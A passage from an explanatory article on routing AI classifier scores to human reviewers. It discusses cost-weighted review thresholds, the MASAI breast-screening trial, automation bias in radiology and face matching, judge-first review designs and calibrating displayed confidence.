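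By contrast, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave their own readings roughly the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. That is a guess based on two experiments with very different tasks. Because the two groups differed, though, an organisation should measure *V*(*x*) on its own reviewers rather than use a curve measured on someone else's. Separate cut-offs for each type of reviewer seem less important, since splitting participants by skill, effort or confidence would have improved predicted accuracy by half a point at most.

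#### The estimate for a newer model

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web search, the newer model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Keeping the 2024 curve for people, they calculated that the best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people saw the score and reviewed every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

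That is roughly 40 reviews for each additional correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. Participants took 47 seconds per review on average, so each additional correct answer would take about half an hour of work. This may be optimistic, because it assumes that people do as well on statements where Sol is uncertain as they did on those where GPT-4o was uncertain. Statements that leave a stronger model uncertain after a web search may well be hard for people too. There is also less room for improvement than Sol's apparent errors suggest, because the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 that the researchers checked.

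Hospitals and police forces should not copy any of these cut-offs. The participants were lay people working quickly, and they saw the right answer after every statement, which few real reviewers do. The rule also does not account for the time reviewers spend, and it treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

### When a miss costs ten times a false alarm

The rule can accommodate unequal costs, but a single accuracy curve is no longer enough. The organisation needs two error rates at each score, which it can get from the same data. Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that a reviewer misses a real positive with score *x*, *f*(*x*) the chance that they wrongly flag a negative, and *t* the cost of their time. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the expected costs per case are:

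$$\text{clear unread}=10x\qquad \text{flag unread}=1-x$$

$$\text{review}=10\,x\,m(x)+(1-x)\,f(x)+t$$

The best of the three options is the one with the lowest expected loss. Without a reviewer, the classifier should flag everything scoring above 1/11, or about 0.09, rather than above 0.5.

Now suppose that the reviewer misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives at every score, and that their time is free. The costs for 1,000 cases at each score are:

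| Score, *x* | Clear unread | Flag unread | Review | Cheapest at ten to one | Cheapest if errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 995 | 105 | Clear | Clear |
| 0.05 | 500 | 950 | 145 | Review | Clear |
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 700 | 370 | Review | Review |
| 0.60 | 6,000 | 400 | 640 | Flag | Review |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, people should review outputs with scores between 0.10 and 0.90. If a miss is ten times as bad, they should review scores between 0.011 and 0.47. Counting each review as a twentieth as bad as a false alarm narrows this second range slightly, to between 0.016 and 0.45.

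The lower limit falls because even a small chance of a miss is now worth checking. The upper limit falls because reviewers also dismiss some real positives. Among 1,000 cases that score 0.60, the reviewer would remove 360 false alarms but dismiss 60 real positives, and those 60 misses do as much harm as 600 false alarms. An organisation that sends its most confident flags for review as a precaution may therefore increase its risk if reviewers are free to dismiss them.

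A ratio of ten to one might suit a flag that leads to a second scan, but not one that leads to an arrest, where a false alarm is itself a serious harm. The fixed 10% error rates are also a simplification, since reviewers who know that misses are serious will flag more readily. The organisation should measure both rates after telling reviewers how serious each kind of error is.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

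In breast screening, missing a cancer is very harmful, and most programmes are unwilling to leave any mammogram unread. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each one. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI's score could determine which mammograms need the second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system, Transpara, that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks over suspicious areas after first looking without them. They were instructed to recall for further tests any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

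*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers detected in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, a 29% higher rate in groups of nearly equal size. False positives were almost the same, at 772 and 765. The AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' goal of showing that the AI-supported rate was at most 20% higher than the standard one. The confidence interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer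 interval cancers to 18% more, so Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the result when it announces "Fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

The two results are also harder to reconcile than the announcement suggests. Radiologists using the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Taken at face value, this means that most of the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light after those two years, or never. Treating a cancer earlier could save a life, but treating one that would never have come to light only does harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least likely to progress, did not increase. But the trial followed a single round of screening,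 so it can't establish how many of the extra cancers would never have come to light.

#### What the trial does not isolate

MASAI compared standard practice with a package that combined score-based allocation of readers, visible scores, marks on the images and the instruction to recall the top 1%. No group received only one of these components.

The allocation saved work because most examinations no longer had a second reader. The increase in cancers detected probably had another cause, since there is no obvious reason why removing a reader would help find more. The visible scores, the marks and the recall instruction are all plausible causes. The researchers showed radiologists the scores hoping to make them more cautious about recalling low-scoring women and more alert with high-scoring ones. A hospital that adopted only the allocation rule could expect to save reading time, but the trial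 gives no grounds for expecting it to find more cancers.

Despite the instruction to recall, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, which helps to explain why false positives didn't rise. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. A less experienced group might have dismissed fewer of the AI's incorrect flags or more of its correct ones.

### Leaving low scores unread

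MASAI kept a person on every examination. An earlier analysis of its first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how little some of that reading found:

| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
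| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, the programme would have avoided three-quarters of its first readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. But radiologists had information that the AI lacked. About a quarter of the women they recalled from scores 1 to 9 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Any scheme that automatically clears low scores needs another way to send such cases to a person, and someone should still check a sample of what it clears.

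Counting only the cancers that radiologists found also understates how many could be missed by leaving examinations unread. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective analysis of a sample with extra cancer cases, not reading examinations scored 1 to 5 would have removed 54% of examinations and missed 1.6% of the cancers found at screening. Those examinations also included 24.3% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had already missed these, so skipping the images would not have caused additional misses, but it would have removed any chance of a better reader catching them.

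*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. When the AI's score decided how many people, if any, read an image, screening found about as many cancers as conventional reading did (a ratio of 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.07). It also led to 11% fewer recalls and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. Using the AI as an independent second reader also preserved detection, but people had to do extra work to settle its disagreements with the first reader.

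One of the pooled studies, by Lauritzen and colleagues, simulated sending people only the images with uncertain scores. The AI cleared the women with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the very highest, and two radiologists read the rest. For every 10,000 women, this would have meant 47 fewer recalls and one fewer cancer found. However, like 11 of the 13 studies, it relied on readings that radiologists had made before any AI changed which images they saw. The fact-checking experiment suggests that people's accuracy can shift when the mix of cases and the information about them change, which a simulation based on past readings can't capture.

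### Reviewing disagreements

A score can also direct people to cases where they and the classifier disagree. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women in Scotland. Radiologists saw the AI's output only if it had flagged a woman they had decided not to recall, which happened 1,345 times. On a second look, they recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer, about one cancer for every 122 extra reviews. Nearly two-thirds of these reviews took 30 seconds or less.

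This targets misses much more efficiently than a blanket second reading, and the radiologists' first judgements stay independent of the AI. By itself, it added about 6% more work in this study. To offset that, the researchers also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI whenever the AI agreed with the first reader that a woman needed no recall. Together, the two changes would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings and almost the same recall rate. The extra cancers are real, but the saving in readings assumes that first readers are just as careful when they know there may be no second reader.

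The Scottish study also had cases that the AI did not read, a problem any routing rule will face. A software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and another 1,260 examinations were of types it could not read. MASAI's rule was to give such cases the standard double reading. An organisation that has already cut its staff to match the expected number of reviews may not have enough people to do that.

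## Deciding what the reviewer sees before judging

The organisation has to decide whether and when a reviewer sees the classifier's output. Most of the systems described so far show it from the start. The reviewer could instead judge the case independently before seeing it, or ask for it only when unsure. The organisation could also never show the reviewer the output, and have a second person settle any disagreement between the reviewer and the classifier.

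| When the reviewer sees the output | Cost in time | Error it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Little or none | Missing what the classifier caught | The reviewer may follow a wrong output |
| After an independent read | A full read of every case, plus a second look at disagreements | Accepting a wrong output without examining the case | The reviewer may cling to a wrong first answer |
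| On request | A full read, plus a second look when unsure | Being misled on cases the reviewer can judge alone | Nobody catches confident mistakes |
| Never, with a second person for disagreements | A second person's read of every disputed case | Both following a wrong output and clinging to a wrong answer | Nobody rechecks a case where the person and the classifier make the same mistake |

An independent read is hard to arrange when people receive only flagged cases. In the screening clinic described earlier, the reviewer knows before opening any of the 585 scans that the classifier flagged it. Hiding the marks on the image conceals only the location it flagged. A blind read would require unflagged scans in the same queue. Adding 585 of them would double the work and would include, on average, fewer than one of the ten missed tumours. Blind reading adds much less work where people already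 read every case, as in breast screening.

### Seeing the output first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that links each level of suspicion to a next step. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

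| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience greatly affected radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and barely affected it otherwise. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

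The 60-point gap in inexperienced readers' accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from right ones with the harm from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Exact BI-RADS grades are also hard to agree on. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a later study by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), trainee radiologists working alone matched the experts' grade only 47% of the time. If the inexperienced readers in the 2023 experiment would have done about as well alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 27 points and right ones raised it by about 33.

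The suggestions came from a simulated system, with errors deliberately planted in 30% of those in the main set. A real product would probably be wrong less often, so the total harm would be smaller. But each error might do more harm, because readers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI's marks. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

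False marks did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39% when readers saw the AI's marks. On one of these mammograms, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so once they saw the AI's marks, which carried suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them, which could explain the rise in specificity. In this study, the danger came when the AI marked nothing, although the test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

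The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a small change compared with a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may therefore have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, but the fixation rate is an average over the whole image, so it doesn't show whether they did.

An AI's false marks can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both without the AI and with its false marks.

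### Face-matching labels

At automated passport gates, software compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and an officer supervises its decisions. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments that imitated this task, with 30 students in each. The students judged 210 pairs of photographs, 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

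| Instructions | Accuracy on same-person pairs, right label → wrong label | Accuracy on different-person pairs, right label → wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 81% → 72% | 69% → 61% |
| Check each pair carefully, as some labels are wrong | 85% → 66% | 70% → 48% |
| The same, after two blocks with no wrong labels | 25 points lower | 39 points lower |

Telling people to ignore the labels did not remove their influence. Pairs of photos showing two different people matter most at a border, because a "same" label on such a pair corresponds to the gate accepting an impostor. In the second experiment, students judged 69% of these pairs correctly when the label was "unresolved". A correct label raised that by one percentage point, and a wrong label lowered it by 21.

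The third experiment was designed to build trust by giving feedback in the first block and showing wrong labels only in the last. The 39-point drop that followed is the most alarming result but also the least reliable, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair in that block. Across both kinds of pair, accuracy with wrong labels was clearly lower than in the first experiment, but not clearly lower than in the second.

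Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students might have been attending to the labels instead of the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The labels didn't make people worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, although they should have if they drew attention away from the faces. They did change how much resemblance people required before answering "same". Volunteers mistook different people for the same person 25% of the time when pairs were labelled "same", 17% when they were labelled "different" and 19% when they had no label.

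The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step, and the effect was nearly the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% because half the labels were right, and their effect offset that of the wrong ones.

#### Harder faces and unchanged confidence

Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the task with a digital mask over one face in each pair. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false matches from 16% to 21% without masks, and from 13% to 33% with them. The label's effect on how much resemblance people required to call two faces a match more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.45 standard deviations.

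Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, and people became more dependent on the label. Their average confidence was 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 3, both with and without masks.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The labels shifted their judgements less, by 0.16 and 0.25, but accuracy was no better. Their confidence was 1.97 and 1.94, slightly lower than the 2.11 in a group that saw unmasked faces and no labels. So confidence sometimes falls when the task gets harder, but the drop is too small to serve as a warning.

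Current commercial algorithms would have judged all of these pairs correctly. The impostors they do accept are likely to be close lookalikes. People would find those even harder to judge, as they do when choosing from a list of similar candidates.

### Judging first, then seeing the output

An obvious way to limit the influence of labels is to record reviewers' own judgement first. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each received three of 21 examinations of the arm or hand and decided whether anything was wrong. They decided again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and a third time after seeing its verdict and percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

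| Group and AI verdict | Before the AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

If these changes are taken at face value, feedback improves accuracy when the AI is right in more than about a quarter of cases, or more than about 42% for students. Even this poor AI was right often enough to exceed both thresholds.

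However, participants made their first judgements one image at a time and their last after seeing the whole examination again, so the second look may explain some of the gain. The loss is also uncertain, because the paper reports a statistically significant change when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, and only 92 final judgements followed a wrong verdict. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

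Cîrlig and colleagues tested the same order in mammography. Ten trainees each graded 223 breasts alone. Four weeks later they graded them again, this time seeing the AI's output and their own first grade. They changed 216 of 2,230 grades, moving closer to the experts' grade in 131 cases and farther from it in 80. Exact agreement with the experts rose by one percentage point, which could be due to chance, but trainees recognised 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, up from 72%.

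The trainees' confidence changed more than their grades did, rising in 372 readings and falling in 57. In 325 readings the confidence changed but the grade did not, and trainees attributed 271 of those changes to trusting the AI over their own first judgement. The study had no group that took a second look without the AI, so the second look itself may explain some of the changes. Still, a reviewer's confidence after seeing the output is poor evidence that the reviewer has checked it.

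A classifier's output can still influence reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who had already estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample then gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. They did this whether or not the AI's figure was better than theirs, and they gave it more weight under time pressure.

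With yes-or-no questions, people seem to have the opposite problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, the person kept it 80% of the time. An independent read therefore seems to protect well against undercorrection but lead to a lot of overcorrection. The results may differ from the pathologists' because people can adjust a percentage partway but must either keep or abandon a "yes".

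### Heatmaps and written explanations

Designers often add explanations to help reviewers spot bad outputs. A heatmap can expose an error if it highlights an irrelevant part of the image. It is much less useful when it highlights the relevant part but the classification is still wrong, and it may draw attention away from a fracture that the classifier missed.

In the radiography study, the heatmap alone did not improve accuracy when the AI was right and slightly reduced it when the AI was wrong. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the verdict. The interface in the 2023 mammography experiment also included a heatmap, and radiologists still followed wrong suggestions.

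Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets included explanations, in 16 versions that ranged from highlighted words to similar examples. Explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. For dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, advice with an explanation was no better than advice without one. Bansal and colleagues, who tested eight of the 16 versions, reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

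However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers in a maze task when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. A written explanation could meet that condition if it cites the line of a record it relies on, because the reviewer can look up the line. If it only gives plausible reasons for a diagnosis, the reviewer still has to do all the original work.

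### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they see or accept an answer. A system might require people to make their own judgment first, impose a delay or show the output only on request. In the best-known test, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, such steps reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced that acceptance most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

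Another reason to ask for the reviewer's judgment before showing the output is that the output discourages people from admitting doubt. In an experiment with 863 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice lowered the rate of "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points, and that raising the stakes did not restore it. Advice also lowered accuracy, by 17 points without stakes and 11 with them. A system that offers "unsure" as an answer should therefore offer it before the output appears. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends an independent first read, marks that the pathologist can switch off, and a record of every override.

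One argument against this step is that Berger and colleagues found people reluctant to switch from their first answer. If the classifier is much better than the reviewer, making the reviewer more attached to a first answer will do harm. Forcing people to think also can't supply knowledge they lack. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

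None of the radiology experiments above compared judging first with seeing the output first on the same cases, so we can't tell from them how much the order matters. An organisation can find out by randomly assigning the order and counting both kinds of error. Requiring reviewers to judge first looks most promising where they are competent to judge the case alone and wrongly accepting an output would have serious consequences.

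Showing the output only on request is a less demanding form of forcing. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes this option in a mathematical model of ways to use AI. In that model, only people who see the AI's recommendation before judging are drawn towards it. The approach depends on people knowing when they need help. The chest X-ray experiment provides some support for that, since the radiologists gained from the AI mainly when they were unsure. But people comparing masked faces were just as confident as before, so they would have had no reason to ask for help.

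### Keeping the two judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement in which nobody has to weigh the output at all:

1. A person and the classifier judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the classifier's output.

If each person is right with probability *h*, the classifier is right with probability *c*, and their errors are unrelated, the accuracy of this arrangement is:

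$$hc+h^2(1-c)+(1-h)\,c\,h$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the classifier are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the classifier is right and the second person agrees with it. With *h* at 0.75 and *c* at 0.80, accuracy is 86%, and 35% of cases need a second person. If the first person instead saw the classifier's answer and switched at the rates given above, accuracy would be 79%.

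The measured advantage over showing people the classifier's advice was smaller, averaging 4.45 percentage points, though it appeared in all ten datasets. It was smaller partly because people and classifiers tend to fail on the same cases. When the first person was right and the classifier was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. About a third of cases needed the second person, or roughly seven extra reads for each additional correct decision.

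Combining separate judgements from people and the AI is not a good safeguard against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, this method gave the right answer 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice. It was still more accurate overall because it did 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. It also needs people who are competent at the task. On one set of hotel reviews, people alone spotted fakes 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the formula for combining their judgements gives only 69%. Three of the 16 versions with explanations were more accurate than the combined separate judgements, all on those reviews.

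An organisation with a few experts should use them as second readers. Pairing a weak first reader with a strong second reader raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving the weak reader advice, while pairing two weak readers lowered it by one point. These results come from recombining judgements people had already made. In practice, the second reader would know the case was disputed and might judge it differently.

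When an AI replaces one of the two readers in breast screening, the extra work of settling disagreements has varied a lot. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which independent human reads halved but 38% more cases went to arbitration. It also cites an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues, in which arbitration rose by 11% but total human reads still fell by 41%.

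## Showing the model's confidence to reviewers

A reviewer who sees "tumour, 90%" will probably assume that nine out of ten such outputs are right. A classifier's raw score rarely supports that assumption, because modern neural networks tend to be overconfident (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*). For example, it might rain on only 70% of the days to which a model gives a 90% chance of rain.

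Some confidence figures aren't meant as probabilities. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested an AI that sorted throat biopsies into four grades, from healthy to invasive cancer. The confidence percentage it displayed was the gap between its probabilities for the two most likely grades. If it gave invasive cancer 60% and the second most likely grade 30%, it would display 30%.

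### Calibrating scores on local cases

An organisation can turn raw scores into probabilities by counting:

1. Collect recent local cases with known answers, in their ordinary mix, leaving out any that the classifier was trained on.
2. Run the classifier on them and group the cases into bins by score.
3. Divide the number of positives in each bin by the number of cases in it.
4. Show reviewers that share instead of the raw score, after checking it on fresh cases.

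If 200 cases score between 0.85 and 0.95 and 140 of them are positive, the screen should show 70% for scores in that range. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about six points either way. With 20 it is about 20 points, so small organisations need wide score ranges. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it sets the ranges from the data, while never giving a higher raw score a lower probability. With a small sample, it can fit the ranges to chance variation.

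The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and frequency across the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{\text{bins}}\frac{\text{cases in bin}}{\text{all cases}}\times\left|\,\text{share positive}-\text{average score}\,\right|$$

Isotonic regression cut this error from 8.9 points to 0.8 for Nizri and colleagues' model, which predicts rain from Australian weather data, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

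A low average calibration error can hide a serious problem when positives are rare. Suppose the screening clinic's classifier gave all 585 flagged scans a score of 0.9 and scored the other 9,415 perfectly. Only 15% of the flags are right, so their scores are about 75 points too high on average, but the average error across all 10,000 scans is 4.4 points. Anyone checking calibration should look at the error in the score ranges that reviewers will see.

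### When the base rate changes

Calibration at one site may not carry over to another. Suppose a classifier gives a score of about 0.9 to 18% of positive cases and 2% of negative ones, and two sites each run it on 1,000 cases:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 10% |
| Positives scoring about 0.9 | 90 of 500 | 18 of 100 |
| Negatives scoring about 0.9 | 10 of 500 | 18 of 900 |
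| Chance that a case scoring 0.9 is positive | 90% | 50% |

The classifier behaves identically at both sites. Site B simply has more negatives to be wrong about. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counts, using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

$$\text{odds at B}=\text{odds at A}\times\frac{\text{base-rate odds at B}}{\text{base-rate odds at A}}=9\times\frac{1/9}{1}=1$$

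Odds of 1 are a probability of 50%. At a third site with a base rate of 1%, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 8%.

This correction works only if positive cases tend to get the same scores at both sites, and so do negative cases. That fails if site B's patients are younger or have milder disease, or if its scanners are older. Site B then has to recount its own cases. Any site should also recount when its equipment or source of referrals changes.

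### Whether calibration changes decisions

Nizri and colleagues tested how people respond to calibrated probabilities. In one task, 150 online workers saw a chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people read a loan application, rated how likely they were to approve it, and could change their answer after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

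Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions tracked the predictions. The correlation rose slightly in the rain task and fell slightly in the loan task. It was clearly higher when the researchers also applied a correction from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

According to that theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is:

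$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With *γ* at 0.71, which an earlier survey estimated for Americans, people perceive 90% as 79% and 10% as 17%. The correction inverts this curve so that people perceive the model's calibrated confidence. The researchers' approximate version displays a calibrated 80% as 94% and a calibrated 20% as 13%.

This result is weaker support for the correction than it looks. The study measured agreement with the predictions, not whether people made better decisions, and people's stated trust in the model didn't change. Pushing probabilities towards 0 and 100 also makes the differences between cases more obvious, which might raise the correlation even if prospect theory isn't the reason. The correction also makes the displayed probabilities less calibrated, since outputs displayed as 94% are right only 80% of the time. A reviewer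 who tracks how often the model is right will notice, and an auditor will later find that the organisation displayed a figure it knew was too high. It would be safer to display the calibrated number unless a local trial shows that the corrected one leads to fewer errors.

### Confident accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a fictitious AI's judgement on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people answered on an identical slider. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

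The more confident the AI was, the further people's answers were from its own, especially when it called an account a lie. The table shows results for the AI's most confident judgements. People's positions are calculated from the average gaps and the midpoint of the AI's confidence range.

| AI's accuracy | AI's judgement | AI's position | People's average position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Lie | −45 | −19 | 26 |
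| 89% | True | +45 | +30 | 15 |
| 54% | Lie | −45 | −5 | 40 |
| 54% | True | +45 | +22 | 23 |

"Reject" is too strong a word, because people did move towards the AI's judgement. When the 89% AI leaned only slightly towards "lie", their average answer was about +3, and its most confident accusations moved them 22 points further towards "lie". They didn't go as far as the AI did, but anyone who answers cautiously will end up further from an extreme judgement than from a mild one.

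At least for the better AI, a simpler explanation for the difference between accusing and clearing is that people leaned towards believing the accounts even when the AI was undecided. Compared with its hesitant judgements, its confident ones moved people about 22 points when it accused and 17 when it cleared. Accusations moved people less than clearances only with the 54% AI (6 points compared with 11).

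People's caution lowered their accuracy. Given one true account and one lie, the AI that was 89% accurate rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, while people who saw its judgements did so 76% of the time. But the researchers had assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its high-confidence judgements were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. The experiment can't show how people would respond if confidence did predict accuracy. Loconte and colleagues also found that the effect of confidence on accusing and clearing depended on the AI's accuracy, but this result disappeared when they put back the 120 participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

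### The same evidence with an AI label

Reviewers may also discount a result because of where it comes from. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to estimate the chance of a urinary tract infection in six written cases, before and after seeing a positive or negative result. The result came from either a dipstick urine test or an AI tool, assigned at random. The doctors knew the accuracy of their source, which was 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity in both groups.

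Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after seeing a dipstick result, and by 41% less after seeing an AI result. Of those who saw the AI's results, 34.1% largely ignored them, compared with 6.7% of those who saw the dipstick's.

At this accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so the negative is stronger evidence. These are the estimates that the paper's fitted weights imply for a doctor who starts at 50%:

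| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors who saw the dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's result | 65% | 35% |

The doctors interpreted dipstick results almost perfectly but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally strong evidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training had taught the doctors that a negative dipstick is good evidence against infection, and that they had no such rule for the AI. As a result, doctors were 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

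Some discounting may have been reasonable, because the AI tool drew on the patient's clinical history and the doctors had already read part of that history in the case description. But they didn't adjust for overlap when the researchers pointed it out. In a second stage, doctors saw both the AI and dipstick results, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those doctors should have changed their estimates by about seven points less than doctors who were told the two results were independent, but they changed them by just as much.

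Stating a classifier's sensitivity and specificity is therefore not enough. If reviewers record their own estimate first, the software could do the arithmetic and show that a negative result lowers an estimate of 50% to 25%. Huang and colleagues did not test such a display.

### Numbers, coloured bands, words or no display

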